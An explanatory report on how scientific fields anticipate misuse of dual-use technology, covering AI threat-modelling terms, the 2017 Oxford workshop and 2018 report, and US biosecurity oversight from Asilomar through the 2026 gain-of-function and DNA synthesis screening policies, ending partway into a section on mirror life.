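# How scientific fields anticipate the misuse of dual-use technology, and how shared threat modelling can be funded

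## What does it mean to anticipate the misuse of a technology?

Anticipating the misuse of a technology means working out in advance who might use it to cause harm, what steps they would take and what would get in their way. Biologists have faced this task with pathogens, chemists with poisons, physicists with nuclear fission and cryptographers with codes. Researchers in artificial intelligence came to it later, and some looked to the older fields for methods. A threat model sets out the findings in writing, along with how bad the harm would be. The work has to be shared, and therefore funded, because one group can rarely write a good threat model alone. A virologist knows what is hard about growing a virus, a police analyst knows which groups have tried, and a software company knows what its product can do.

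### The basic terms

A dual-use technology has beneficial uses and can also cause harm, though the term sometimes refers more narrowly to technology with both civilian and military uses. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) gives the example of delivery drones, which need not differ much from drones that carry explosives. It describes AI as dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is", because some tasks that require intelligence are benign and others are not. If that is right, AI researchers cannot avoid the problem just by choosing harmless topics, though caution about particular projects may still make sense.

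Misuse is deliberate. A driver who rams a shop window to rob the shop has misused the car, whereas one who skids into it on ice has had an accident. Not everyone uses the word this way. Brundage and colleagues write at one point of "unintentional forms of AI misuse", such as biased algorithms, though they leave these out of their study.

Uplift is how much a tool improves someone's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with what they could do without it. It depends on the person and the other resources they have, as well as the tool. Satellite navigation, for example, greatly helps a visitor to an unfamiliar city but barely helps a taxi driver who has worked there for twenty years. Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who attempt a task with an AI system to people who attempt it with, for example, only the internet. These experiments are called uplift studies. The *International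 AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, uses "marginal risk" for the equivalent measure across society, which is how much a model's release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose.

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. For example, a note on the front door saying where the spare key is hidden helps the courier, but a burglar can read it too. People who study threats face the same problem. Bengio and colleagues point out that researchers who test whether an AI system helps with weapons work, or who publish their findings, may inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Many researchers therefore test on harmless substitutes, such as synthesising a medicine or culturing low-risk bacteria, and accept some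 doubt about how well the results apply to the dangerous tasks.

Tacit knowledge is practical skill, such as riding a bicycle, that people learn by doing and can hardly pass on in writing. In a laboratory, it is a barrier to misuse because someone with the complete written protocol may still fail at the bench. AI has begun to lower that barrier, though it is unclear by how much. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Troubleshooting is a large part of laboratory skill, but not all of it.

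A chokepoint is a step, material or supplier that most routes to harm must pass through, so a control there has the most effect. If an island has only one bridge, for example, police looking for a stolen car leaving the island need to watch only that bridge. Mail servers play a similar role in email, and Brundage and colleagues credit part of the relief from spam to the companies that own these servers and run filters on them. Some AI developers now look for chokepoints in their own threat models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores companies' safety policies, quotes one developer as identifying "critical steps in major risk scenarios" so that it can stop users from getting past them. The reviewers gave that company 50% on this point, partly because it had offered no comparable analysis of other dangers, such as losing control of an AI system.

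### Accidents and deliberate harm

Many fields use "safety" to mean protection against accidents and "security" to mean protection against deliberate harm. In AI, the meanings have shifted. Bengio and colleagues call an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and use "security" for resistance to technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of the underlying code.

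The distinction between deliberate attacks and accidents is clearer than the terms used for it. Unlike a hazard such as an icy road, an attacker studies the target and adapts to its defences. A burglar, for example, will try the back door once the front door has a better lock. An engineer can estimate the rate of accidents from past failures, but a count of past attacks is a weaker guide to future ones because an adversary can change plans. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for people who audit AI systems, separates intentional attacks from unintentional failures for much the same reason, treating threat modelling and quality assurance as different disciplines.

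Several famous precedents for anticipating the harms of a technology concern only accidents, not misuse. Brundage and colleagues cite two meetings as proof that researchers have risen to similar challenges before. At Garmisch in Germany in 1968, a NATO conference built agreement about the growing risks from software that was late, over budget and full of bugs. At Asilomar in California in 1975, biologists discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They promoted a moratorium on certain experiments and started research into biological containment. Both meetings are good evidence that scientists can organise early around a risk. They are much weaker evidence about how to deal with someone who intends harm, because a sealed laboratory that keeps a microbe from escaping does not stop an employee with a key from taking it out.

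### The parts of a threat model

The term "threat model" comes from computer security. Defenders start with a system they want to protect, such as a bank's website. They list what it holds that is worth stealing, who would want it, where an outsider could get in and which weaknesses would let them, and then decide what to fix first. Bengio and colleagues describe threat modelling in this general sense as "a process for identifying threats and vulnerabilities to a system".

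The bank's website is the target of the attack, but a dual-use technology, such as a laboratory machine or an AI model, is more often a tool for attacking somebody else. An AI model can be both, since a thief might steal it and then use it to defraud other people. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) distinguishes unauthorised access, which means breaking in, from unauthorised use, which means that someone with legitimate access uses the model for a forbidden purpose.

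The institute wrote that document for the developers of large general-purpose models. NIST, the US standards agency, released this draft of voluntary guidance after more than 70 experts had commented on an earlier version. It is unusually explicit about what a threat model, which it calls a "threat profile", should contain. There are four elements: the malicious task, the actor, how the actor could use the model and how harm would follow. The advice on risk assessment adds motives, resources, existing barriers and society's defences. Together these make seven parts. The table sets them out for spear phishing (fraud by an email tailored to one victim), which Brundage and colleagues analyse at some length.

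| Part | What the modeller asks | Spear phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who might do this, and how many such people are there? | A small criminal group |
| Aim | What do they want? | Money, or the password to a company's accounts |
| Resources | What skill, time, funds and tools do they have? | Ordinary computers, few staff, a poor grasp of the victim's language |
| Steps | What must they get right, in order? | Pick a victim, research the victim's contacts, write a message that a colleague might have sent, collect the money |
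| Obstacles | What makes the steps hard? | Each victim takes hours of skilled work |
| Consequences | How bad is success? | One person's savings, or thousands of people's if the group can work at scale |
| Safeguards | What has somebody put in place to stop it? | Spam filters, staff training, bank checks on odd payments |

Roughly, an obstacle is a difficulty that exists anyway, while a safeguard is something a person installed and can strengthen. The distinction is not always clear.

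Writing out the steps of an attack shows where a new tool would help the attacker. An AI system that researches people and writes fluent messages in any language removes most of the skilled labour from the middle steps. As Brundage and colleagues observed, the attacker no longer needs to speak the victim's language. The same system may do little to help collect the money. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes more generally that harming the public often requires a chain of tasks, only some of which a model can assist, and that controls on physical materials may affect the real risk more than the model's capabilities do. A threat model therefore needs more than a test of what a model can do. The actor also matters. A criminal gang and a state would use software that finds security flaws differently, so each needs its own threat profile.

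### The Oxford workshop of February 2017

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* came out in February 2018, a year after the study began. By then, its subject had come up in a US congressional hearing, at a workshop organised by the White House and in a Department of Homeland Security report. Researchers had also studied particular dangers, such as the subversion of autonomous weapons. But Brundage and colleagues judged that nobody had yet analysed the subject as a whole, and that work on AI and society had paid more attention to unintended harms.

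On 19 and 20 February 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, hosted a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Miles Brundage of the institute and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge chaired it. Their two centres organised it with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The participants met under Chatham House rules, which let people use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

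The first morning consisted of background talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, with an emphasis on little-studied risks. In the afternoon the participants split into small groups twice, first to discuss areas of security and possible scenarios, then to discuss defences. A smaller group returned on the second day to plan the next steps. They agreed that the field needed a research agenda, and they voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable so that the report could focus on those. Brundage, Avin and their co-authors then drafted the report and sent it to all the participants and to other specialists. It was published in February 2018, a year after the meeting. It had 100 pages and 26 authors from 14 institutions (Cussins, 2018, *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*).

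The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk said in its notice of the event that the organisers had invited experts in cybersecurity, AI governance, AI safety, counter-terrorism and law enforcement. The published list of participants has 36 names. Eleven are listed with the Oxford institute or the Cambridge centre, and seven with OpenAI, DeepMind, Google or Microsoft Research (one person belongs to both groups). Most of the others came from universities, think tanks and charities. Computer security was well represented, including by Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge. But the list includes no government departments or police forces, and only one organisation devoted to biological risk, the Organization for Global Biorisk Reduction. Nobody on it came from a body that works mainly on chemical or nuclear weapons.

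On the published evidence, this was a meeting of AI researchers and people in closely related fields. However, an affiliation is a poor measure of what a person knows, and an official who attended might have preferred to stay off a public list. Later exercises have involved a wider range of people. For the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), 30 governments, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated an advisory panel, whose members included officials from the US Department of Commerce and the British science ministry.

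### What the 2018 report recommended

Brundage and colleagues considered only deliberate harm, and only technology that had at least been demonstrated or might plausibly exist within five years. They sorted threats into digital, physical and political domains. They expected AI to expand existing threats by making attacks cheaper, to introduce new threats, and to make attacks more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace. The three domains do not include biological and chemical weapons, which have their own section in the 2026 survey by Bengio and colleagues.

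Four recommendations followed. The first two were that policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate, prevent and mitigate malicious uses, and that AI researchers and engineers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let it influence what they choose to study, and approach the relevant people when they can foresee a harmful application. Both reflected a worry from the workshop about a vicious circle. Policymakers who do not understand the technology may write bad rules, and researchers who fear bad rules, lost funding or a tarnished reputation may then avoid the subject, which keeps policymakers ignorant. The recommendation to policymakers therefore included a duty not to impede research unless the benefits were commensurate.

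The other two recommendations deal more directly with what AI could learn from outside the field. The first was to identify best practices in fields with more mature methods for dual-use problems, such as computer security, and adopt them where they fit. The workshop's clearest candidate was red teaming, in which an organisation has experts attack its own systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does. The second was to bring a wider range of people into the discussion, including national security experts, civil society, businesses that build AI into their products, ethicists and the general public. Given the participant list, this seems partly to acknowledge that the workshop itself drew on too narrow a group.

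Computer security was the nearest model, but the authors had others in mind too. In Appendix B, a collection of questions for later researchers, they name chemistry, biological engineering, cryptography and nuclear technology as fields with long experience of dual use. These fields have built up informal norms, such as reviewing a paper for danger before publication, and formal laws, such as export controls. The authors wanted researchers to find out:

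- at what level to govern AI's dual-use side: the whole field, single algorithms, hardware, software or data;
- which norms from other dual-use fields apply to AI;
- what difficulties, if any, are peculiar to AI;
- whether there are exemplary cases in which a field dealt with dual-use concerns effectively;
- what the failures of past control measures can teach.

They allowed that the answers might reflect badly on the older fields, and they warned in particular against copying governments' export controls on cryptography.

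They also did not answer these questions themselves. In the main text they described their report as an initial step, and wrote that the remaining work would need commitment from people and organisations with relevant expertise and a proven record. They wrote that more public and private funding would help attract researchers, but did not estimate how much was needed or suggest who in particular should provide it.

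## How have biologists overseen research that could be misused?

Biologists began to limit their own experiments in the 1970s because they feared an accident. Rules aimed at deliberate misuse came about thirty years later. In the United States, the government has imposed both sets of restrictions mainly as conditions of research funding, so they have often not covered researchers who work without that funding.

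### The 1974 pause, Asilomar and the NIH Guidelines

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in some rodents, and colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria got out. Berg postponed the experiment. But by 1973 other researchers had found an easier way to cut and join DNA from different organisms, which would soon allow many laboratories to do similar work.

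In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. The first might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the second would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The request had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows laboratories complied.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions where the estimated danger was greater. These included physical precautions, such as filtered air and restricted entry, and biological ones, such as using strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They judged a few experiments too dangerous to do with the precautions then available.

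The organisers kept biological warfare off the agenda. The narrow focus probably helped the participants agree within four days, but it left out a real danger. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, came into force a month after the meeting. The Soviet Union had signed it, but in those years was building a secret weapons programme that would use the new genetic techniques.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar scale into detailed guidelines in 1976. Institutions it funded had to follow them and set up a local biosafety committee, which now needs at least five members, including two from outside the institution. Under the current rules, institutions must also register the committee and update its details every year (NIH, 2026). They must report significant accidents and violations within 30 days, and some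 exposures to dangerous agents immediately.

Companies without NIH grants could ignore the guidelines, though many followed them voluntarily. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that covered all such research within its borders, whoever paid for it. Another gap lasted much longer because the guidelines apply to a technique. A committee may have to review a harmless bacterium with one added gene but not a dangerous natural virus. In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace the guidelines with a policy on all biohazards, including natural pathogens and toxins. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), open for responses until 19 October, also promised less bureaucracy for low-risk work. Both the guidelines and the proposed policy are mainly about whether an experiment can be done safely, and neither makes it the local committee's main job to ask what a hostile reader could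 do with the results.

### The Fink report and the advisory board

Three events drew attention to the question of how to oversee research that could be misused. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that they had accidentally made a mouse virus far more lethal. That autumn, someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in the United States, killing five people. In 2002, another team made poliovirus by chemical synthesis.

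The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, set up a committee under Gerald Fink, a geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, appeared in 2004. The committee named seven classes of experiment that deserved review before they began. They were experiments that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
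- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe dangerous;
- make a pathogen spread more easily;
- change the range of species that it infects;
- help it to escape diagnosis or detection;
- help somebody turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

The committee wanted scientists to do most of the oversight themselves. Existing biosafety committees would review proposals first, journals would consider the risks of publication, and a new national board would give advice. This system was cheap and quick to set up because the biosafety committees already met. But their members had been chosen for their knowledge of containment, and few knew much about weapons or terrorists.

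To apply classes of this kind, researchers also have to predict their results. The Australian team had not expected a deadlier virus, so reviewers of its plans might well have found nothing to worry about. Reviewing the work again when results come in can reduce this problem, and later US policies include this step.

The US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004. In 2007 the board proposed a definition of dual-use research of concern, roughly life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to do serious harm. The board could recommend rules but could not make them or stop an experiment. The government turned the definition into a policy in 2012.

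### US policy from 2012 to 2025

That policy came in March 2012, during a dispute over whether to publish two studies of bird flu. Federal agencies had to search the research they were funding for projects that combined one of 15 listed agents and toxins with one of seven worrying effects, much like those in the Fink report. For each project they found, they had to agree with the researchers on a plan to reduce the risk. Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, reported that the government proposed a companion policy in February 2013, soon after bird flu researchers had ended a voluntary halt to their work. The final version, in 2014, made universities responsible for the first review and required each to set up a review committee and name a contact person.

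The advantage of a list is that researchers can tell whether their work is covered. But this list included no coronaviruses, and a project could have any of the seven effects and still escape review if its pathogen was not among the 15.

A series of accidents at US federal laboratories in 2014, including the discovery of forgotten vials of smallpox, turned attention back to safety. In October of that year, the government paused funding for certain gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced properties. The pause covered work that might make influenza or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more dangerous. It ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a new review process based on White House guidance from January of that year. The process required senior officials to review projects likely to create a highly transmissible and highly virulent pathogen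 before funding them.

Very few projects went through this review, and the public learned little about them. Critics objected to the secrecy and to the rules' exclusion of research without federal funding. Boston University said in 2022 that one of its studies fell outside the rules for this reason, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. Covid kills a small share of the people it infects, but it spread so widely that it killed millions. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times* that the advisory board's draft recommendations therefore broadened the definition of research needing review beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate. The board had begun this work in January 2020 but paused it so that members could deal with the pandemic, Zimmer and Mueller (2023) wrote.

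The White House acted on the advice in May 2024 with a policy that merged the separate systems for dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens, and widened both. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* article reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, attributes the change to the pandemic and to concern about US-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan. The final rules were still narrower than those proposed the year before. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had pressed for tighter control for over a decade, gave them an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). His only regret was that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. In an opinion article summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, other supporters called the policy the world's clearest set of rules for this kind of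 science. They wanted Congress to extend it to privately funded work, and wanted rules on AI tools for designing microbes and toxins.

Universities spent a year preparing for the policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that told the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In the order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), he accused the previous administration of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight. The order ended federal funding for such research in countries of concern, including China and Iran, and suspended funding elsewhere until a new policy was ready.

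Lipsitch gave the order cautious support. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a charity that works on nuclear and biological dangers, welcomed some of its measures against misuse but warned that it also threatened research that protects people from disease. By July 2025, agencies had suspended dozens of grants. On behalf of 40 organisations, ASM, the microbiologists' society formerly called the American Society for Microbiology, protested to NIH that some of these grants paid for work essential to public health (ASM, 2025).

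### The policy of 20 July 2026

The replacement came more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the list of agents and bans federal funding for what it calls "dangerous gain-of-function research". Research falls under the ban if it meets two conditions. First, it must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes in a biological agent or its hosts:

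1. The agent becomes more harmful. A footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules.
2. The agent disrupts helpful immunity, or a vaccine against it works less well.
3. The agent resists treatments that are useful in medicine or farming, or becomes harder to detect.
4. The agent becomes more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate.
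5. The agent infects different hosts or tissues.
6. People, animals or plants become more susceptible to it.
7. An eradicated or extinct agent exists again.

These are almost exactly the seven effects in the 2012 policy. Under that policy, they led to closer oversight, and only for research on the 15 listed agents. Now they can lead to a ban on research with any microbe or toxin that can cause harm.

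The second condition is that the research could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", which means substantial damage to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. The policy gives the example of a surge in hospital admissions that stops the health system from working properly. The damage may come from an information hazard as well as from an escaped microbe. This condition keeps the ban from covering a large part of microbiology. For example, researchers often adapt a human virus to infect mice so that they can test drugs on them. This changes the virus's hosts, but the ban applies only if the work could cause damage on that scale. If the work would contribute to a vaccine or treatment, reviewers should weigh that benefit against the possible harm.

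A separate category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, consists of work that "could potentially result in" one of the seven outcomes and could do the same kind of damage. A project counts only if specialists think the outcome has a non-trivial likelihood, not if they consider it possible but highly unlikely. Agencies may fund such projects only after an independent body has checked that they do not meet the definition of the banned kind.

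Before applying for a grant, the researcher must decide whether the project belongs in either category and attest to the answer in writing. If it might, the researcher and a committee at the institution, called the institutional review entity, draft a first analysis of risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with relevant scientific knowledge and no conflict of interest. A designated official then certifies the application, and the institution attests that it was evaluated correctly.

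If an agency is considering the project for funding, the researcher and the committee must write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The plan must include any changes to the experiment that would keep it from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research, and may add safeguards such as better cybersecurity or restricted access to materials. The agency sends everything to the single independent review body that serves the whole government. The body's members must include specialists in microbiology, law enforcement, intelligence-related security, ethics and public health. It should make a recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 days in an emergency or for urgent national security work. It must also publish a report each year.

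After receiving funding, researchers must keep checking whether their project meets the definition of banned research. If it does, they must stop at once and tell their institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. This rule would cover an unexpected result like that of the Australian mouse study.

The review body may audit up to 25% of negative attestations, in which researchers declare that their project raises no concern. The policy sets no minimum, so the body could audit none. The number it checks matters because a false or mistaken attestation is the easiest way for a dangerous project to get past oversight.

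Under the policy, institutions and researchers can be penalised for failing to recognise dangerous research as well as for lying about it. They can lose current federal funding at once and be ineligible for new life-science funding for up to five years. One person's violation may count against the whole institution. Compliance also becomes "material" to the government's decision to pay, so a false statement about it can lead to liability under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

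The policy treats purely computational work much more lightly. It does not prohibit such work, even when researchers use software to design new biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved. The government is to list these entities, which may be countries, institutions or individuals. The ordinary rules apply if a team proposes to make what the software designed. The White House science office is to convene an interagency group to monitor developments where AI meets biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* observed that this approach oversees the technology without banning its use. The distinction between physical and computational work is easy to apply, but a dangerous design could itself be an information hazard, which the policy's own definitions recognise as a kind of harm.

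### What had taken effect by December 2026

The White House dated the policy 20 July but released it on 28 July, and people have counted its deadlines from both dates. The policy also sets conflicting deadlines for agencies to issue guidance, 180 days in its first section and 120 days in its fourth.

| Task | Time allowed | Counting from 20 July | Counting from 28 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the independent review body | 90 days | 18 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 |
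| List the entities of concern | 120 days | 17 November 2026 | 25 November 2026 |
| Issue guidance to institutions | 120 days (180 in the first section) | 17 November 2026 (16 January 2027) | 25 November 2026 (24 January 2027) |
| Set up institutional committees and name contacts | 180 days | 16 January 2027 | 24 January 2027 |
| Write the new conditions into grants and contracts | 180 days | 16 January 2027 | 24 January 2027 |

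CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gave mid-November as the implementation date. That fits the 120-day deadline for guidance, but not universities' later duties. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, counted from the policy's release. This earlier date is probably the right one, because the deadlines run from when the policy was issued. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from the federal health preparedness office, gives the date of issue as 20 July.

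By December 2026, the deadlines for the review body and the list of entities had passed on either count, as had the shorter of the two deadlines for guidance. It is unclear whether the agencies met them. The institutional committees and the new grant conditions were not yet due. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, kept all suspended projects on hold until both the guidance and the review body existed. Forty projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the controversy.

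The government appears to have adopted the ban in July 2026, while the 2025 suspension was still in force. The system for telling acceptable projects from banned ones was at best very new.

### The dispute over the new policy

When the government released the policy, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya explained its reasons in the *Wall Street Journal*. As Nextgov reported, he argued that some categories of research are too risky to pursue, that risks must be assessed in all biomedical research, and that researchers, institutions and funders should answer for their reports. In his official statement, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026), he asks scientists to think about the risks and benefits of every experiment, whether or not it counts as high-risk. The health preparedness office says that one clear standard now replaces "multiple,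 complex and subjective policies", and that the government does not intend to impede basic research or the development of medicines.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight but calls the policy's definitions broad and the boundary between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous. It expects the policy to shut down work the country needs to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect, prevent and treat illness.

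Much of the complaint about the policy's wording is justified. One category covers research with "a substantial risk" of an outcome, and the other covers research that "could potentially" lead to it. A scientist has to judge which category an unfinished experiment will fall into, and a whole university may lose its funding if the scientist is wrong. The definition of a risk mitigation plan is also confusing because it rules out using the plan to allow potential dangerous gain-of-function research, while the policy's own table permits agencies to fund such research after review.

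Some people who want tighter rules are also unhappy. Lipsitch said that the possible ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", in a press report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Both outcomes are plausible, because cautious researchers may abandon useful projects for fear of the penalties, while careless or dishonest ones may tick "no" and never face an audit. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was intended "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease, according to the same report.

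The suspension of the tuberculosis projects gives the critics some support. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is unlikely to cause the sudden catastrophe that the policy describes. However, agencies suspended the projects under the 2025 order, which covered only work that could have significant consequences for society but did not spell out those consequences, as the 2026 policy later did. If the review body applies this fuller test sensibly, it should release many of the projects, and its decisions will be better evidence about the policy than the wording is.

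The dispute reflects a trade-off between ease of use and coverage. The 2012 list was easy to follow but missed coronaviruses. A definition based on consequences can cover a pathogen that nobody has thought of yet, but applying it requires judgement, and people will disagree. A compromise would be to keep the broad definition and add worked examples over time, as courts do with precedents. The review body's annual reports could provide these examples if they explain its decisions in enough detail.

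### DNA synthesis as a chokepoint

Reviews and attestations depend on researchers to report on their own work. They can improve the behaviour of people who mean well, but someone who wants to cause harm will lie or not report at all. DNA synthesis allows a different kind of control, because laboratories often order the DNA they need online from companies that make it chemically. Before shipping an order, the company can check whether the sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer is a real person with a legitimate use for it.

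Companies began screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids although no law required it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the effort to the poliovirus synthesis of 2002. By the mid-2000s, private groups had written screening software that companies could use. Several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening procedure.

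The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 that in one respect asked for less than the consortium did. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* explains that the federal method compared an order with a database of known sequences and considered only the closest match. Consortium members had a person review the full list of matches. But the federal method examined sequences at a finer resolution and had clearer criteria. Officials knew their method had been criticized, but thought it would be hard to write consistent rules for when an order needed human review.

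Voluntary screening puts the companies that do it at a disadvantage, because it costs money and delays orders. Competitors that skip it can charge less and deliver sooner, and a criminal would choose to buy from them.

Under the 2024 framework, agencies were to require anyone spending federal life-science funds on synthetic DNA, or on machines that make it, to buy from suppliers that followed the screening rules. Parts of the framework took effect on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, the executive order called for a replacement. Suppliers under the 2024 framework largely vouched for their own screening, so buyers could not easily tell how well it worked.

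Pressure for a stronger rule grew during the wait. An open letter of 3 June 2026, described in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Its signatories included life scientists, former White House officials and, as Nextgov reported, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They warned that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of the hands of "bad actors". If they are right, controls on materials become more important, because someone who gets advice from an AI model would still need to obtain the DNA.

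The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, people and organisations with federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that NIST has verified. It must also check its customers' identities, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

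NIST will also try to get test orders past the screeners and suppliers. This is the main improvement on the 2024 system, which CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research organisations, describes as relying mainly on self-attestation. The penalties for buyers resemble those in the July policy.

The new rules also cover benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. These make screening orders less effective, because their owners no longer need to order each sequence. The rules therefore require the machine itself to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, though they allow limited offline use under conditions that NIST verifies.

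None of this was fully in force by December 2026. NIH issued its guidance on 13 November, eight days after the policy. Grant holders must be buying synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers by 13 July 2027, and benchtop machines by 11 October 2027, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a bulletin for its researchers. Until then, the earlier NIH requirements apply.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A supplier with both federal and private customers may choose to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. Because a terrorist is unlikely to have federal funding, much of the policy's benefit depends on whether suppliers extend the same checks to all their customers. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes they will, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting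 in *Science*. He thinks the policy will make misuse harder, but is concerned about orders too short to require screening.

In the same report, Gronvall also points out that the rules cover new benchtop machines but not the many already in use. The government only encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs for those. She adds that researchers can alter existing DNA without ordering a whole new sequence, so screening is "one of many" tools, and she wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Drew Endy of Stanford University says in the report that the move from voluntary to verified screening is real progress, but he doubts that NIST will have the funds to do so much work so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding, so the quality of the tests depends on future budgets.

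Foreign suppliers are harder to regulate, since US law cannot bind a company that never sells to Americans. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that companies abroad could still adopt screening to keep their American customers. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

Congress could close the domestic gap. The proposed Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act would make screening mandatory for every supplier that sells to US customers, with audits and test attacks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. Major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that covers the whole market. Such a law would also stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks. In November 2026, NTI urged Congress to combine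 the House and Senate screening bills and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027.

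## How did biologists come to oppose mirror life before anyone could make it?

Most rules on dangerous pathogens and DNA orders followed a discovery or an accident, but biologists objected to mirror life before anyone knew how to build it. In 2019 some of them were looking for money to work towards building it, and by the end of 2024 several of them were asking funders not to support that work.

### What a mirror organism would be

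Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. With few exceptions, life uses only one form of each molecule. For example, the sugars in DNA are right-handed and the amino acids in proteins are left-handed. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. None exists. Existing life could not evolve into one, because a cell would have to reverse all its molecules at once, so someone would have to build it in a laboratory.

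A mirror bacterium should grow just as well as the ordinary bacterium it copied if it has suitable food and no other life around it. The danger lies in how it would interact with other organisms. Whether biological molecules bind to one another depends largely on their shape, so a receptor that fits one molecule may not fit its mirror image, much as a right hand does not fit a left glove. Immune cells use such receptors to detect bacteria. They also cut up bacterial proteins, which helps the body make antibodies, but the enzymes that do the cutting work badly on mirror proteins.

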